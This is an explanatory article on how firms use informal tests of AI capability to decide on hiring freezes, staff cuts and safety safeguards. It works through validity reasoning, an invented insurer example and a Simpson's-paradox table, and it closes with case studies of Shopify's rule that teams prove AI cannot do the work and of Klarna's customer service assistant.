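# Informal AI capability checks as gates for hiring and automation

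## From an AI test to a staffing decision

Organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to tie staffing decisions to judgments of what it can do. One company requires managers to show that AI cannot do a piece of work before they may hire a person for it. Another cuts a team after a chatbot trial goes well. AI developers make a similar judgment for safety when they assess whether a new model could substitute for their own junior researchers, and they tighten their precautions if it could. Most of these decisions concern large language models, which produce text and code on request, or agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company database.

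Such decisions often rest on an informal capability check, which is a test or judgment of what an AI system can do, made without a defined sample of work, a scoring rule fixed in advance or a comparison group. A check does little harm until it becomes a gate, meaning a rule or habit that makes a staffing or safety decision depend on the result. Some gates are written policies. Others are habits, such as a finance director asking whether AI could do the work each time someone requests a new post.

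### The kinds of check

The best evidence on how people test AI at work comes from teams that build products with it, who have more reason to test carefully than a manager with a vacancy to fill. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 such practitioners. Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", unstructured tries of the system, and only three could explain at all clearly what they did in them. A survey of 27 AI product companies in *AlphaEval* (2026) found that about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria and that 70% left testing to developers as a side task. Both samples are small, but their findings are consistent. Van der Maden and colleagues defend the vibe check as a sensible response to software that behaves unpredictably. It is surely a sensible way to decide what to test next, but a much weaker basis for a hiring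 freeze.

The simplest check is a demo, in which someone types a few requests and reads the responses. People can infer too much from it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether that changed their view of how it would do on another. They collected nearly 19,000 such judgments. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes had serious consequences, the trend reversed, because a short interaction left people overconfident about the largest models. The models tested are long out of date, but people may generalize from a few answers in the same way with newer ones.

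A pilot statistic is a number from a limited live trial, such as the share of customer chats that a bot closed without help. It at least comes from real work, but it tends to lack a comparison. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that only 39% of surveyed teams compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Its score is formal enough for the tasks tested, but a firm can easily turn it into an informal check by using it for a role the benchmark didn't sample. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto the US labor market and found them concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management work is an estimated 88% digital but supplied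 only 1.4% of the test examples. The benchmarks also largely left out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Some employers give the model their own hiring test, often a work sample, in which a candidate does a piece of the actual job. These tests don't measure many abilities that an employer can assume in a human candidate but not in a model, such as remembering next week what a colleague explained today. Employers can also poll the staff who use the model on whether it could do the job. These staff know the work well, but a poll measures their opinion of the model, and some of them have a stake in the answer.

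An executive forecast involves no test. In the best-known expert warning, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that radiologists would be displaced. However, notes on Princeton's website about a talk by the economist Luis Garicano list radiology among the highest-paid medical specialties, with record hiring.

### Three different decisions

Declining to hire, cutting existing staff and, for safety purposes, treating a model as able to replace staff are separate decisions, and a check that is good enough for one may be far too weak for another.

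If a firm declines to hire because it has misjudged the AI, it still has staff who know the work and can notice the mistake, and the manager can reopen the vacancy after a few months' delay. Cutting staff removes the people who would have caught the errors, along with any knowledge they never wrote down, so it should require stronger evidence. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) makes the same point about tests of doctors and nurses, setting a higher standard for the evidence when the risk of a wrong decision is greater.

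The safety decision depends only on capability. A developer may hold that a model needs stronger safeguards once it could serve as a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher, meaning it could take over the role without anyone redesigning it. This threshold doesn't depend on whether the model costs less than the researcher or whether anyone loses a job. A developer can therefore conclude that its model has reached this level and consistently keep hiring. A firm can also freeze hiring to save money, or as a bet on next year's models, without believing that any present system could replace anyone.

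### Why ticked-off tasks do not add up to a role

A task is one piece of work with a recognizable end, such as answering an email or reconciling an account. A role is the changing set of tasks, responsibilities and relationships that one person holds. Forecasts about AI and jobs usually start from tasks, which makes sense because technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. But the share of a role's tasks that AI can do may not show how much of the role has gone, though it is easy to read it that way.

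Predicting what will happen to a job from the tasks a computer can do has failed before. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes a finding by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both used to spend much of their time spotting discrepancies and doing simple arithmetic. After computers took over that work, wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, explains how this can happen. When computers take over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is handling exceptions, solving problems and dealing with clients, which fewer people are qualified to do. If computers instead take over the most demanding part of a job, more people can do the rest, so pay may fall even as employment rises.

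Handovers between AI and people are one reason that the number of steps AI can do doesn't determine how much of the work it takes over. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, fetching the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. If AI does only one of the middle steps, a person has to check its output before the work moves on. If AI does all three middle steps in a row, the person checks only the report, but there is a greater chance that something went wrong along the way. Among workflows with the same share of steps that AI can do, Demirer and colleagues found that AI did less of the work when those steps were more scattered.

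In the same model, a firm may do well to give AI a step that a person does better, because handing the work over costs more than the lost quality. A checklist of AI's capabilities can therefore understate how much of a role AI will take over, as well as overstate it.

A test can also leave out who receives the work and who answers for it. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) centers on the idea that office work is finished when the next person can use it. One public task in GDPval, a benchmark built from professional work, requires a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. In a real grants office, somebody would have to sign off on the tool and file it for later audit, but the test ends when the document is delivered. Hua and colleagues do not consider this a fault in the benchmark, which was never presented as covering the whole workflow,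 but it limits what anyone can conclude about a grant manager's job.

Much of a role also goes unrecorded. Hua and colleagues draw on older studies of ship navigation, in which much of what a team knew was stored in its instruments and records or spread among its members. Even O\*NET, the US government's catalog of occupational tasks, leaves out the order in which people do them. A test based on a job description won't include the phone call to the one colleague who remembers why a customer has special terms.

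How far this protects a role depends on how hard its tasks are to separate. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) calls a job a weak bundle if a firm can separate its tasks cheaply, and a strong bundle if it cannot. In a weak bundle, AI takes over some tasks and the job narrows, so workers lose out if demand for the product does not grow much. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work without replacing the worker. Radiology looks like a strong bundle, because radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that when tasks depend on one another, indices that sum task exposure overstate how many people AI displaces, because workers put the time they save into the remaining tasks.

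### Four inferences from a score to a decision

Whether a check supports a staffing decision depends on its validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of a test result. The term comes from psychological and educational testing, where specialists now judge validity separately for each use of a test. Cook and Hatala illustrate why with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and tracks prostate cancer closely, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because results are often high in men without cancer, lead to needless biopsies, and reveal cancers whose treatment often does no good. The test remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

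Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, proposed treating the reasoning from a score to a decision as an argument, with its assumptions written out. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) uses the example of an algebra test that places college students in either calculus or a remedial course. The decision assumes that the remedial course works and that students who passed the test would gain little from taking it, and an algebra score cannot establish either assumption.

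Later versions of the approach sort the steps into four inferences. For an AI check at work, these are that the score reflects good work (scoring), that it would hold on other tasks of the same kind (generalization), that it would hold on the job (extrapolation), and that it justifies the staffing decision (decision).

A hypothetical insurer has 40 claims handlers. A manager pastes 20 recent customer emails into a language model. Two supervisors read the replies and call 18 of them good, and the insurer stops hiring claims handlers.

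The first inference holds only if all 18 replies marked with a tick were good. If the supervisors judged tone and clarity, and nobody checked whether each reply quoted the right deductible (the part of a claim that the customer pays), a fluent reply with a wrong figure would count as a success. Professionally built tests can also pass wrong outputs. Hua and colleagues audited 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, and found that in 13 of them an output could alter the source data and still pass every test. In one task, which was to upload a file of user records, a script that scrambled all the email addresses passed. Supervisors might also mark down a correct reply because it doesn't sound like the company.

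Next, the insurer has to be able to generalize from the result to the thousands of emails it did not try. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this. The test cases must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from a single population (here, the insurer's incoming emails), and there must be enough of them. If the manager reworded the instructions until the model answered these 20 emails well, the first condition fails. If the emails all came from one quiet week, or the manager skipped the long and confused ones, the second fails. Even 20 randomly chosen emails would be too few for most purposes. With 18 successes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 70% to 97%. With the same share of successes in 400 emails, it would run from 87% to 93%. A model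 that answers an email well once may also answer the same email badly the next time.

In the trial, the manager supplied a clean piece of text, but a handler also has to open attachments, look up the policy, and notice that the same customer claimed for the same phone last year. The mix of work differs too. If the insurer's website already deals with simple questions, the emails that reach a person are the harder ones. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows in a formal model that a system does worse in use than on its benchmark exactly when an organization relies most on the tasks the system handles worst.

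Collecting more studies does not necessarily close this gap. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that two sound studies may not support a conclusion when combined. The insurer might have a vendor's score on written insurance questions and its own study of replies that handlers had corrected before sending. Both could be accurate, but neither would measure how uncorrected replies fare with customers. Reynolds gives a real example from legal research, where vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

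Even if the 90% success rate holds on the job, it applies only to emails, while the insurer's hiring freeze affects all the work handlers do. Suppose emails take up 30% of the handlers' time, reading an AI draft takes a third as long as writing a reply, and handlers rewrite from scratch the one draft in ten that fails. The AI then saves 17% of the team's hours, or about seven posts. If 15% of handlers leave each year, the freeze removes six posts in the first year, which is defensible, and eleven by the end of the second, which is excessive. If the true success rate is 70%, the bottom of the range, the AI saves between four and five posts, and the freeze removes more than that before the first year ends.

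None of those other numbers came from the 20 emails, though the insurer could probably have found staff turnover in its own records in an afternoon. The calculation also assumes that claims do not rise, that handlers can turn scattered saved minutes into finished work, and that the insurer would rather have the savings than faster replies. The last is a value judgment, which Kane counts as part of the argument like any other assumption.

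### False passes and false fails

A check gives a false pass when it leads people to conclude that AI can do a role it cannot do, and a false fail when it leads them to conclude that AI cannot do a role it can.

A false pass usually harms customers first. At the insurer, they get the wrong deductible. The remaining handlers then have to correct the errors, and if the firm has cut jobs, the people dismissed have already lost theirs. The firm itself may find out late, and by then it may have to hire again. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes a team that uses agents to help clinicians obtain approval from health insurers. The team learns of mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval.

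After a false fail, the firm pays wages for work that a machine could do, and customers wait longer. The mistake can also hurt the person the firm hires, whose job may last only a year. The firm can miss large gains. Practitioners interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* reported that agents that took minutes to finish a task were still ten times as fast as people, and that this mattered most on understaffed teams. A hospital that wrongly rejected such a system would leave its clinicians with the paperwork and would probably never learn of the mistake, because it would have no performance records for software it never installed.

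An old test result can also be a false fail, because AI may have improved since the test. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, better AI may not change how a firm should organize its work for some time, and then, past a threshold, make a whole series of steps worth handing over at once. A manager who has tested three releases and seen no benefit could reasonably stop testing just before the release that crosses the threshold. However, newer models don't always give better results. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* kept old models running because upgrades could break agents that worked.

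For a safety gate, underestimating the model is the more harmful error. A developer that wrongly concludes that its model could not replace a researcher goes without safeguards it needs, and people outside the company carry the risk. If it wrongly concludes that the model could, it spends time and money on safeguards it did not yet need. The strong proof of ability that an employer should prudently require before cutting jobs is therefore a dangerous standard for a developer deciding on safeguards.

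## Shopify: teams must show that AI cannot do the work before they hire

Shopify is a Canadian company whose software runs online shops. In late March 2025, its co-founder and chief executive, Tobi Lütke, sent a memo to roughly 8,000 employees. He posted it on the social network X in April, saying that somebody was leaking it. He wrote that teams that want more headcount or resources "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI". He suggested they ask what their area would look like if AI agents were already part of the team.

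The rest of the memo is mostly about getting people to use AI. Lütke called using it well "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify", including executives, and told teams to rely on it heavily when they build prototypes. He also announced that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. As evidence, he said he had seen colleagues use AI to get "100X the work done", but he gave no measurements.

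Journalists often described the rule as a test of whether AI could do the job. Nolan (2025), in *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs*, reported that the company would make new hires only if employees could prove that AI couldn't do the work required. Lütke's own wording sets a harder test. A team must show that its current members, using AI, couldn't get the result they want, so a request can fail even if AI falls well short of being able to do the new hire's job.

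Lütke left almost everything else about the test open. He didn't say who should run or judge it, which tasks it should cover, how long it should last, or what result would be good enough. He also didn't say whether replacing someone who leaves counts as asking for more headcount, which matters a lot in a company of Shopify's size. As written, the rule makes hiring depend on an informal capability check, though Shopify may have settled these details internally.

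### Proving a negative

Lütke put the burden of proof on the team that wants to hire, whereas usually the person who wants to bring in a machine has to show that it works. An inconclusive trial of the AI therefore prevents the hire, just as a successful one would.

The research firm Forrester objected to the headcount rule soon after the memo came out, writing in *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* that "You can't prove a negative". However many times a team fails to get AI to do the work, a skeptical judge can always answer that a better prompt, a different model or another week would have worked. Forrester added that most AI at the time helped workers rather than replacing them, and that companies were already struggling to justify it financially. It did praise Lütke for encouraging people to learn on the job and share their prompts.

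The objection is literally correct, but a team can prove a limited negative. Suppose a support team tries an agent on 30 randomly chosen customer requests and it fails all of them. The team can then be 95% confident that the agent, with that model and those instructions, would succeed on fewer than about 10% of such requests. That would be enough for most hiring decisions. Some teams won't need a trial, for example if the law requires a licensed person to sign off on the work. Lütke asked teams to show *why* they can't use AI, which allows for such reasons. But to prove a limited negative, a team needs a sample of tasks, a standard and a point at which it may stop trying, and he specified none of them.

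The best reply to Forrester is that the rule is meant to make people experiment. If a team seriously tries AI before it asks to hire, it has done what Lütke wanted, whatever the trial showed. The memo supports this reading, because in it Lütke wrote that his earlier invitation to staff to tinker with AI had been "too much of a suggestion". In a podcast interview a year later, *Tobi Lütke* (2026), he described such memos as a way to speed up changes that would otherwise take years, and recalled that AI use "skyrocketed" after this one went out. He gave no figures, and heavier use doesn't show that anyone tested AI properly before asking to hire, but it is what one would expect if the rule pushed people to experiment.

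The rule can also rely on weaker evidence than a layoff would need, since a wrongly refused team can ask again next quarter. That defense is less persuasive for a standing rule that covers every team, because the refusals add up and nobody records what an unfilled post would have produced. A short-staffed team also has less time to run the experiment that might justify the post.

The rule was also lopsided about cost, because teams had to justify a new hire but could apparently use more AI without making a case for it. In the same interview, Lütke described an "unlimited token policy" for staff (tokens are the units of text AI companies bill by) and estimated that Shopify's demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year.

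### Skill, incentives and timing

Lütke called using AI well "an unobvious skill" and suspected that many people give up after one disappointing prompt. A failed trial may therefore show only that the team is bad at prompting. If two teams had identical work, the one that was worse at using AI could have the stronger claim to a new post. According to Podcast Digest's *Shopify CEO on How AI is a Scapegoat for Mass Layoffs*, a summary of another 2026 interview, Lütke had expected junior engineers to do best with AI because they had fewer fixed habits. He later concluded that senior engineers did better because years of practice had taught them how to steer the work. If so, a manager who gives the trial to the newest member of the team will probably underrate the model.

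The team has conflicting incentives. It gets to hire if the AI fails, so it has a reason to choose the hardest tasks or to stop at the first bad draft. But its members are also reviewed on their AI use, and a manager who reports that AI couldn't do something may seem unable to use it. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out.

The memo makes the importance of the reviews seem clearer than it is. Shopify calls them "net impact" reviews, and in the *Tobi Lütke* interview, Lütke justified including AI use in them by comparing two equally good programmers. The one who had taken to AI was having more impact, and he thought it unkind not to tell people so. In October 2026, however, *Shopify CEO* (Southern, 2026) reported him as saying that peer ratings on AI use "didn't matter", and that merely asking about AI use can give a company a reputation to live up to. Both accounts could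 be true if Shopify rewarded results and used the question as a nudge, but employees who read in 2025 that their reviews would cover AI use had little reason to assume this.

The judges had their own incentives. Computing's *Shopify CEO to employees* reports that the finance chief, Jeff Hoffmeister, told an investor conference in March 2025, before the rule became public, that the company could "keep headcount relatively flat". If Shopify had already planned its total headcount, the test would mainly have decided which teams got the available posts. This is an inference, but it makes the rule look more sensible. A company with few posts has to ration them somehow, and ranking requests requires much weaker evidence than showing that AI can replace somebody. The danger is that the posts go to the teams that argue best.

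The test's result could depend as much on its date as on anything the team did. Podcast Digest quotes Lütke as saying of AI programming that "December changed everything", which he credited to Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A team that had shown in the summer of 2025 that AI couldn't build its software might have been wrong by the new year, and might already have hired someone. Lütke's question about imaginary agents creates the opposite risk, that whoever judges the request will refuse a post because of AI that doesn't exist yet. Forrester noted in its comments on the memo that the promise of agents still lay mostly in the future. A team denied a post that spring because of what agents might soon do could have been short-staffed for most of a year, even if the forecast eventually came true.

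### What happened at Shopify

Headcount was already falling before the memo and continued to fall after it. Forrester gives 11,600 employees in 2022, 8,300 in 2023 and 8,100 at the end of 2024, and Computing reports workforce reductions of 14% in 2022 and 20% in 2023. Shopify's annual report, *SHOP Q4 2025 10K*, gives approximately 7,600 at the end of 2025. Headcount therefore fell about 2% in 2024 and about 6% in 2025, the year of the memo. Revenue grew 30% to $11.55 billion in 2025, according to Vimal (2026) in *Shopify posts 30% revenue growth and launches $2bn buyback*, so revenue per employee rose by nearly 40%.

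These figures fit the idea that the rule held hiring down, but they can't establish it. They don't show how many posts teams asked for, how many trials they ran, or how many requests failed because AI could do the work. Before Lütke wrote the memo, Shopify's workforce was already shrinking while its revenue grew by at least 21% a year. In the interview that Podcast Digest summarizes, Lütke himself called AI a scapegoat for layoffs at other companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic. The same doubt should apply to Shopify, because it had also made deep cuts.

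In that interview, Lütke hoped that Shopify would still have between 7,500 and 8,000 people in five years, each 100 times as productive. He can't have derived a target that far ahead from tests of current AI. This again suggests that Shopify plans its total headcount and applies the hiring rule within that plan.

The change in how people at Shopify work is better documented, although most of the evidence comes from Lütke and the podcasts that interviewed him. 20VC's *Shopify's Tobi Lütke on How AI is a Scapegoat for Mass Layoffs* (2026) reports that by May 2026 AI was generating more than half of the company's code. By September, according to the transcript in Farnam Street's *Tobi Lütke*, very few employees wrote code directly. Lütke estimated that up to about half of all pull requests (proposed changes to the company's software) came from chats with an AI agent called River. In November,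 according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *Shopify執行長稱「程式設計師」時代已結束 AI讓多年開發工程縮短至一個週末* (2026), he declared that the job of the programmer who types code line by line was over. But the number of engineers a company needs can't be inferred from the share of code that AI writes, since people still steer the agents, review their output and take responsibility for it.

Lütke gave one example of work for which a team might once have wanted another person. Shopify used to place support staff on its product teams so the teams would hear from customers. AI agents now send every team summaries of what customers say, and he is betting on teams of three to five people partly for this reason. He didn't say whether teams learn as much from a summary as they did from a colleague who had spent the week talking to customers, which a proper test would have to establish.

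By September 2026 he was also complaining about careless AI use. *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes his annoyance with staff who send one another AI-generated emails and code that they never read properly. In the Farnam Street interview he said that lazy work now shows up as too much output rather than too little.

The team that tests whether AI can do a new hire's work may not be the one that has to fix the AI's poor work. Osmonbekov cites a 2026 survey of 962 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, in which over half admitted to sending colleagues AI work that was polished but poor. This was more common where employers encouraged AI use. The 38% who had received such work estimated that fixing it took an average of 3.4 hours a month. These figures are self-reported, and the survey can't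 show that encouraging AI use caused the problem. Still, a team could truthfully report that it had managed without a new hire while colleagues elsewhere did part of the work.

### Similar rules at other companies

Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers with around 1,000 employees, took a similar position that spring. *Shopify is saying the quiet part out loud* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a memo from Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, who saw no sense in hiring "before we learn how to do more with what we have". Kaufman's version doesn't require teams to prove a negative, but it has no obvious point at which they have learned enough to hire. A Shopify team with a good case can at least present it. Goldman suspected that many other executives were replacing new hires with AI without saying so, which is plausible, but unannounced policies are hard to count.

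The language-learning company Duolingo came closer to Shopify's rule and went further in other ways. Osmonbekov reports that its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced in 2025 that a team could add headcount only if it couldn't automate the work. Duolingo would also evaluate employees on their AI use and replace human contractors with AI. In May 2026 von Ahn admitted that he had got carried away because AI writing looked good in demos. He now thought it didn't match the creativity of Duolingo's people at scale. Osmonbekov calls this backtracking, but von Ahn took back his opinion of AI writing and may well have kept the hiring rule.

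His example shows how a demo can mislead a careful person. He said Duolingo might need 1,000 stories and then find that 20% of them were "pure slop". Someone who reads three stories at random from that batch has about an even chance of seeing no bad ones. They would need to read 14 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad story.

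## Klarna: an AI assistant said to do the work of 700 customer service agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company known for its "buy now, pay later" loans, went further than Shopify and stopped almost all hiring in October 2023, although Fortune (2024) reported an exception for engineers. On 27 February 2024, Klarna announced that its new customer service assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. The company equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents.

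The hiring freeze began about three months before the assistant went live, so this pilot statistic can't have caused it. Klarna also had financial reasons to shrink. It had lost about $1 billion in 2022, according to Sifted.

In a mid-2024 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Klarna's chief executive described how the company tested the assistant. One team had built an AI tool to help staff settle disputes between shoppers and shops, and it cleared a backlog the company had always had. The team then tried letting AI answer customers directly. Klarna's rule was that customers must know when they are talking to AI, but a bug hid this from them in a few thousand conversations. People at Klarna read the transcripts and thought the AI had done very well. They became less nervous about launching it as customer satisfaction approached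 the level human agents achieved.

This accidental trial was much better than a demo because it involved thousands of real customers, none of whom could rate the AI lower for being a machine, and because Klarna had a standard for success. But the standard was an average, which can't show which customers the AI served badly.

### From the freeze to late 2026

Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024. Banking Dive took these figures from the filing for Klarna's stock market listing, in which the company credited AI for the decline. About 20% of Klarna's staff leave each year, according to Fortune (2025). At that rate, a company that starts with 4,352 people and replaces nobody will have about 3,480 a year later, even if its AI doesn't work.

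Outsourcing explains part of the earlier fall. In the summer of 2023, Klarna moved 250 customer service jobs in Sweden and Germany to the contractor Foundever, Sifted reported. That autumn it moved about 500 more jobs in ten countries to Foundever and Accenture, according to Payments Dive. These transfers could account for more than half of the reduction in 2023.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organizing customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna began a pilot with freelance agents who work remotely and choose their own hours. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the pilot had two agents at the time, and that Klarna still wasn't replacing people who left other parts of the company.

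Klarna has since raised its claims for the assistant. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it did the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. In February 2026 he described human service as a "VIP experience" and said Klarna was recruiting agents from among its customers. He also expected total headcount to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, Fortune (2026) reported. If a fifth of the staff left each year and Klarna replaced nobody, headcount would fall below 2,000 in about two years, so Klarna could do a good deal of hiring and still meet the forecast. In November 2026 Klarna announced a separate AI assistant for shopping, returns and restaurant bookings (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

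### What the figure of 700 counts

The 700 is an estimate of how many fewer agents Klarna needed. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, an interview from early 2024, Siemiatkowski said the company normally needed 3,000 outsourced agents and now needed "a little more than 2,000". The $40 million by which Klarna expected to improve its profit that year was the difference between what it had budgeted for its customer service suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. Gizmodo's *Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People* pointed out that Siemiatkowski didn't explain how the company had calculated the 700.

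Klarna's AI assistant took two thirds of the chats, but the need for agents fell by only about 23%. If the agents had only answered chats, the average chat left to them would have to involve more than six times as much work as the average chat the AI took. They presumably also handled phone calls, emails and disputes, so the real gap is probably smaller. Still, Klarna seems to have avoided the crudest mistake of claiming that an AI handling two thirds of the chats could replace two thirds of the agents.

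Klarna's speed figures are easier to misread. Customers got an answer from the AI in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before. But the 11 minutes measure the customer's time, not the agent's. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that human agents often run several chats at once, so customers wait while the agent helps somebody else. If 700 agents split 2.3 million chats, each would handle about 3,300 a month, which leaves roughly three minutes of work per chat.

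By May 2025 Siemiatkowski was counting "errands" instead of chats. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant handled about 1.3 million errands a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. That is about 1,600 errands per person each month, half the earlier figure for chats. An errand may take several conversations, or Klarna may have left out conversations that didn't resolve anything. Without a definition of "errand", nobody outside the company can tell whether the AI was doing more than a year earlier.

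A workload figure like Klarna's depends on what happens after the chat. If a customer gets a useless answer and writes again the next day, the AI's volume goes up. If the AI passes a customer to a person, the company may still credit the AI with a chat that the person handled. Klarna reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries, which is evidence in its favor, but it gave no number for complaints or for chats passed on. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant in 2024 and found that it made nothing up, but that it recited the help documents and then quickly handed over to human support. Ivanova reports that Orosz called it "a filter to get to customer support".

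### Why the easy cases flatter the average

Companies usually automate the easy cases first. Many of Klarna's customers only wanted to know whether a payment had gone through. When the AI handles most of these questions, its average result looks good partly because the questions are easy.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A company gets 1,000 chats a day, 600 simple and 400 complex. It gives all the simple chats and 50 of the complex ones to an AI that does worse than its staff on both kinds.

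| Invented example | Simple chats | Complex chats | Satisfied customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the AI | 600 (90% satisfied) | 400 (60% satisfied) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |
| AI | 600 (85% satisfied) | 50 (40% satisfied) | 530 of 650 (82%) |
| Staff, alongside the AI | none | 350 (60% satisfied) | 210 of 350 (60%) |
| AI and staff together | 600 | 400 | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

The AI's average is higher than the staff's average from either before or after the change. The company could truthfully announce that its AI satisfies customers at least as well as people do, even though satisfaction among all its customers fell from 78% to 74%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The staff also look worse, because their score drops from 78% to 60% even though they serve each kind of customer just as well as before.

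The easy cases distort the staffing estimate too. Suppose the company has 100 agents, and a simple chat takes an agent 3 minutes while a complex one takes 12. The AI handles 65% of the chats but only 36% of the work, so it frees 36 agents rather than 65. If the 120 customers it failed to satisfy all then need a human agent, it frees only about 27 agents.

Klarna's own case may be less extreme. Siemiatkowski said that about 30% of customers didn't use the AI, most commonly because they immediately typed "Agent", which he blamed on bad experiences with older chatbots. Some of those customers must have had simple questions, so the staff kept some easy work. He has also said that AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently than people do, but that customers with complex problems tend to be more satisfied with a skilled agent. If he is right, Klarna's AI was better than its staff at simple questions,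 unlike the AI in the example. But by his own account, the average still hides a difference between the two kinds of work.

### The 700 people who were not fired

Klarna laid off about 700 people in May 2022, and the 700 in its 2024 announcement is a separate figure that happens to match. Many reports nevertheless say that Klarna fired 700 employees and replaced them with AI. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*, for instance, says the 2022 layoffs were "to make way for the new technology". ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022, and Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company had cut those jobs because investors' mood had changed, and that none of the people it laid off were customer service agents.

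The agents whose work the AI took over were employed by Klarna's contractors. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Klarna used four or five large firms with more than 650,000 employees combined, and that these firms move agents to other clients when Klarna needs fewer. In mid-2024 Siemiatkowski said that nobody had lost a job "as far as I know". CX Dive reported that by February 2026 he was saying this without the qualification.

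This is plausible, because firms of that size can absorb a few hundred people and agents often leave such jobs. But the assurances all come from Klarna, which didn't employ the agents. Even if all the agents found other work, the contractors may have hired fewer new people, and nobody would have recorded that as a job loss.

### A failure, or a success pushed too far?

Many headlines in May 2025 treated Klarna's change of course as proof that its AI had failed, and some evidence supports this. The chief executive had spoken of lower quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". That September, Business Insider reported that Klarna had moved marketing, engineering and legal staff into customer support. The report was based on three employees' accounts, according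 to Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*. Klarna had first told these staff that their roles were no longer a priority, so it may have been finding work for surplus staff rather than responding to an emergency. It is unclear how many people it moved.

The company's accounts also make the savings look smaller. Fintech Takes found that spending on customer service and operations fell by $47 million in 2023 and by $37 million in 2024, so the larger drop came before the assistant launched. This comparison slightly understates AI's effect, because Klarna's staff were already using AI tools before the launch. In the third quarter of 2025, the same costs rose to $50 million from $42 million a year earlier, but Klarna had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

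The best evidence that the AI assistant didn't fail is that it was still handling two thirds of inquiries in May 2025. If Klarna had decided that it was bad at answering customers, the company would have sent chats back to people. Klarna mainly wanted the new human agents to replace outsourced ones. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the headlines were wrong and that the AI was taking on harder questions. For example, it could now tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it couldn't do at launch.

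The evidence that the AI got better is weaker. Its work rose 22%, from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853, while the number of users grew 32% in the final year alone, so the AI could have reached 853 just by answering the same sort of questions for more people. Klarna also kept quoting its first-month results. The 82% improvement in response times that it cited in May 2025 is the original fall from 11 minutes to two.

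On balance, the evidence better fits the view that Klarna relied too heavily on a useful system. Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*, noted that "lower quality" seemed to contradict the company's steady satisfaction scores. Both could be true if the AI answered payment questions well while people with harder problems struggled to reach anyone who could help. Siemiatkowski's remedy suggests something similar, since he kept the AI and proposed spending more on the human agents. He has said the outsourced agents had limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates.

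The forecasts that Klarna's chief executive made about AI were much less accurate than his claims about the assistant. In February 2025 he had said that AI could already do every job that people do. Three months later he admitted that he tended to expect things in three months that would probably take three years. Klarna could change course easily because it had never stopped using human agents, whereas the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse 45 job cuts.

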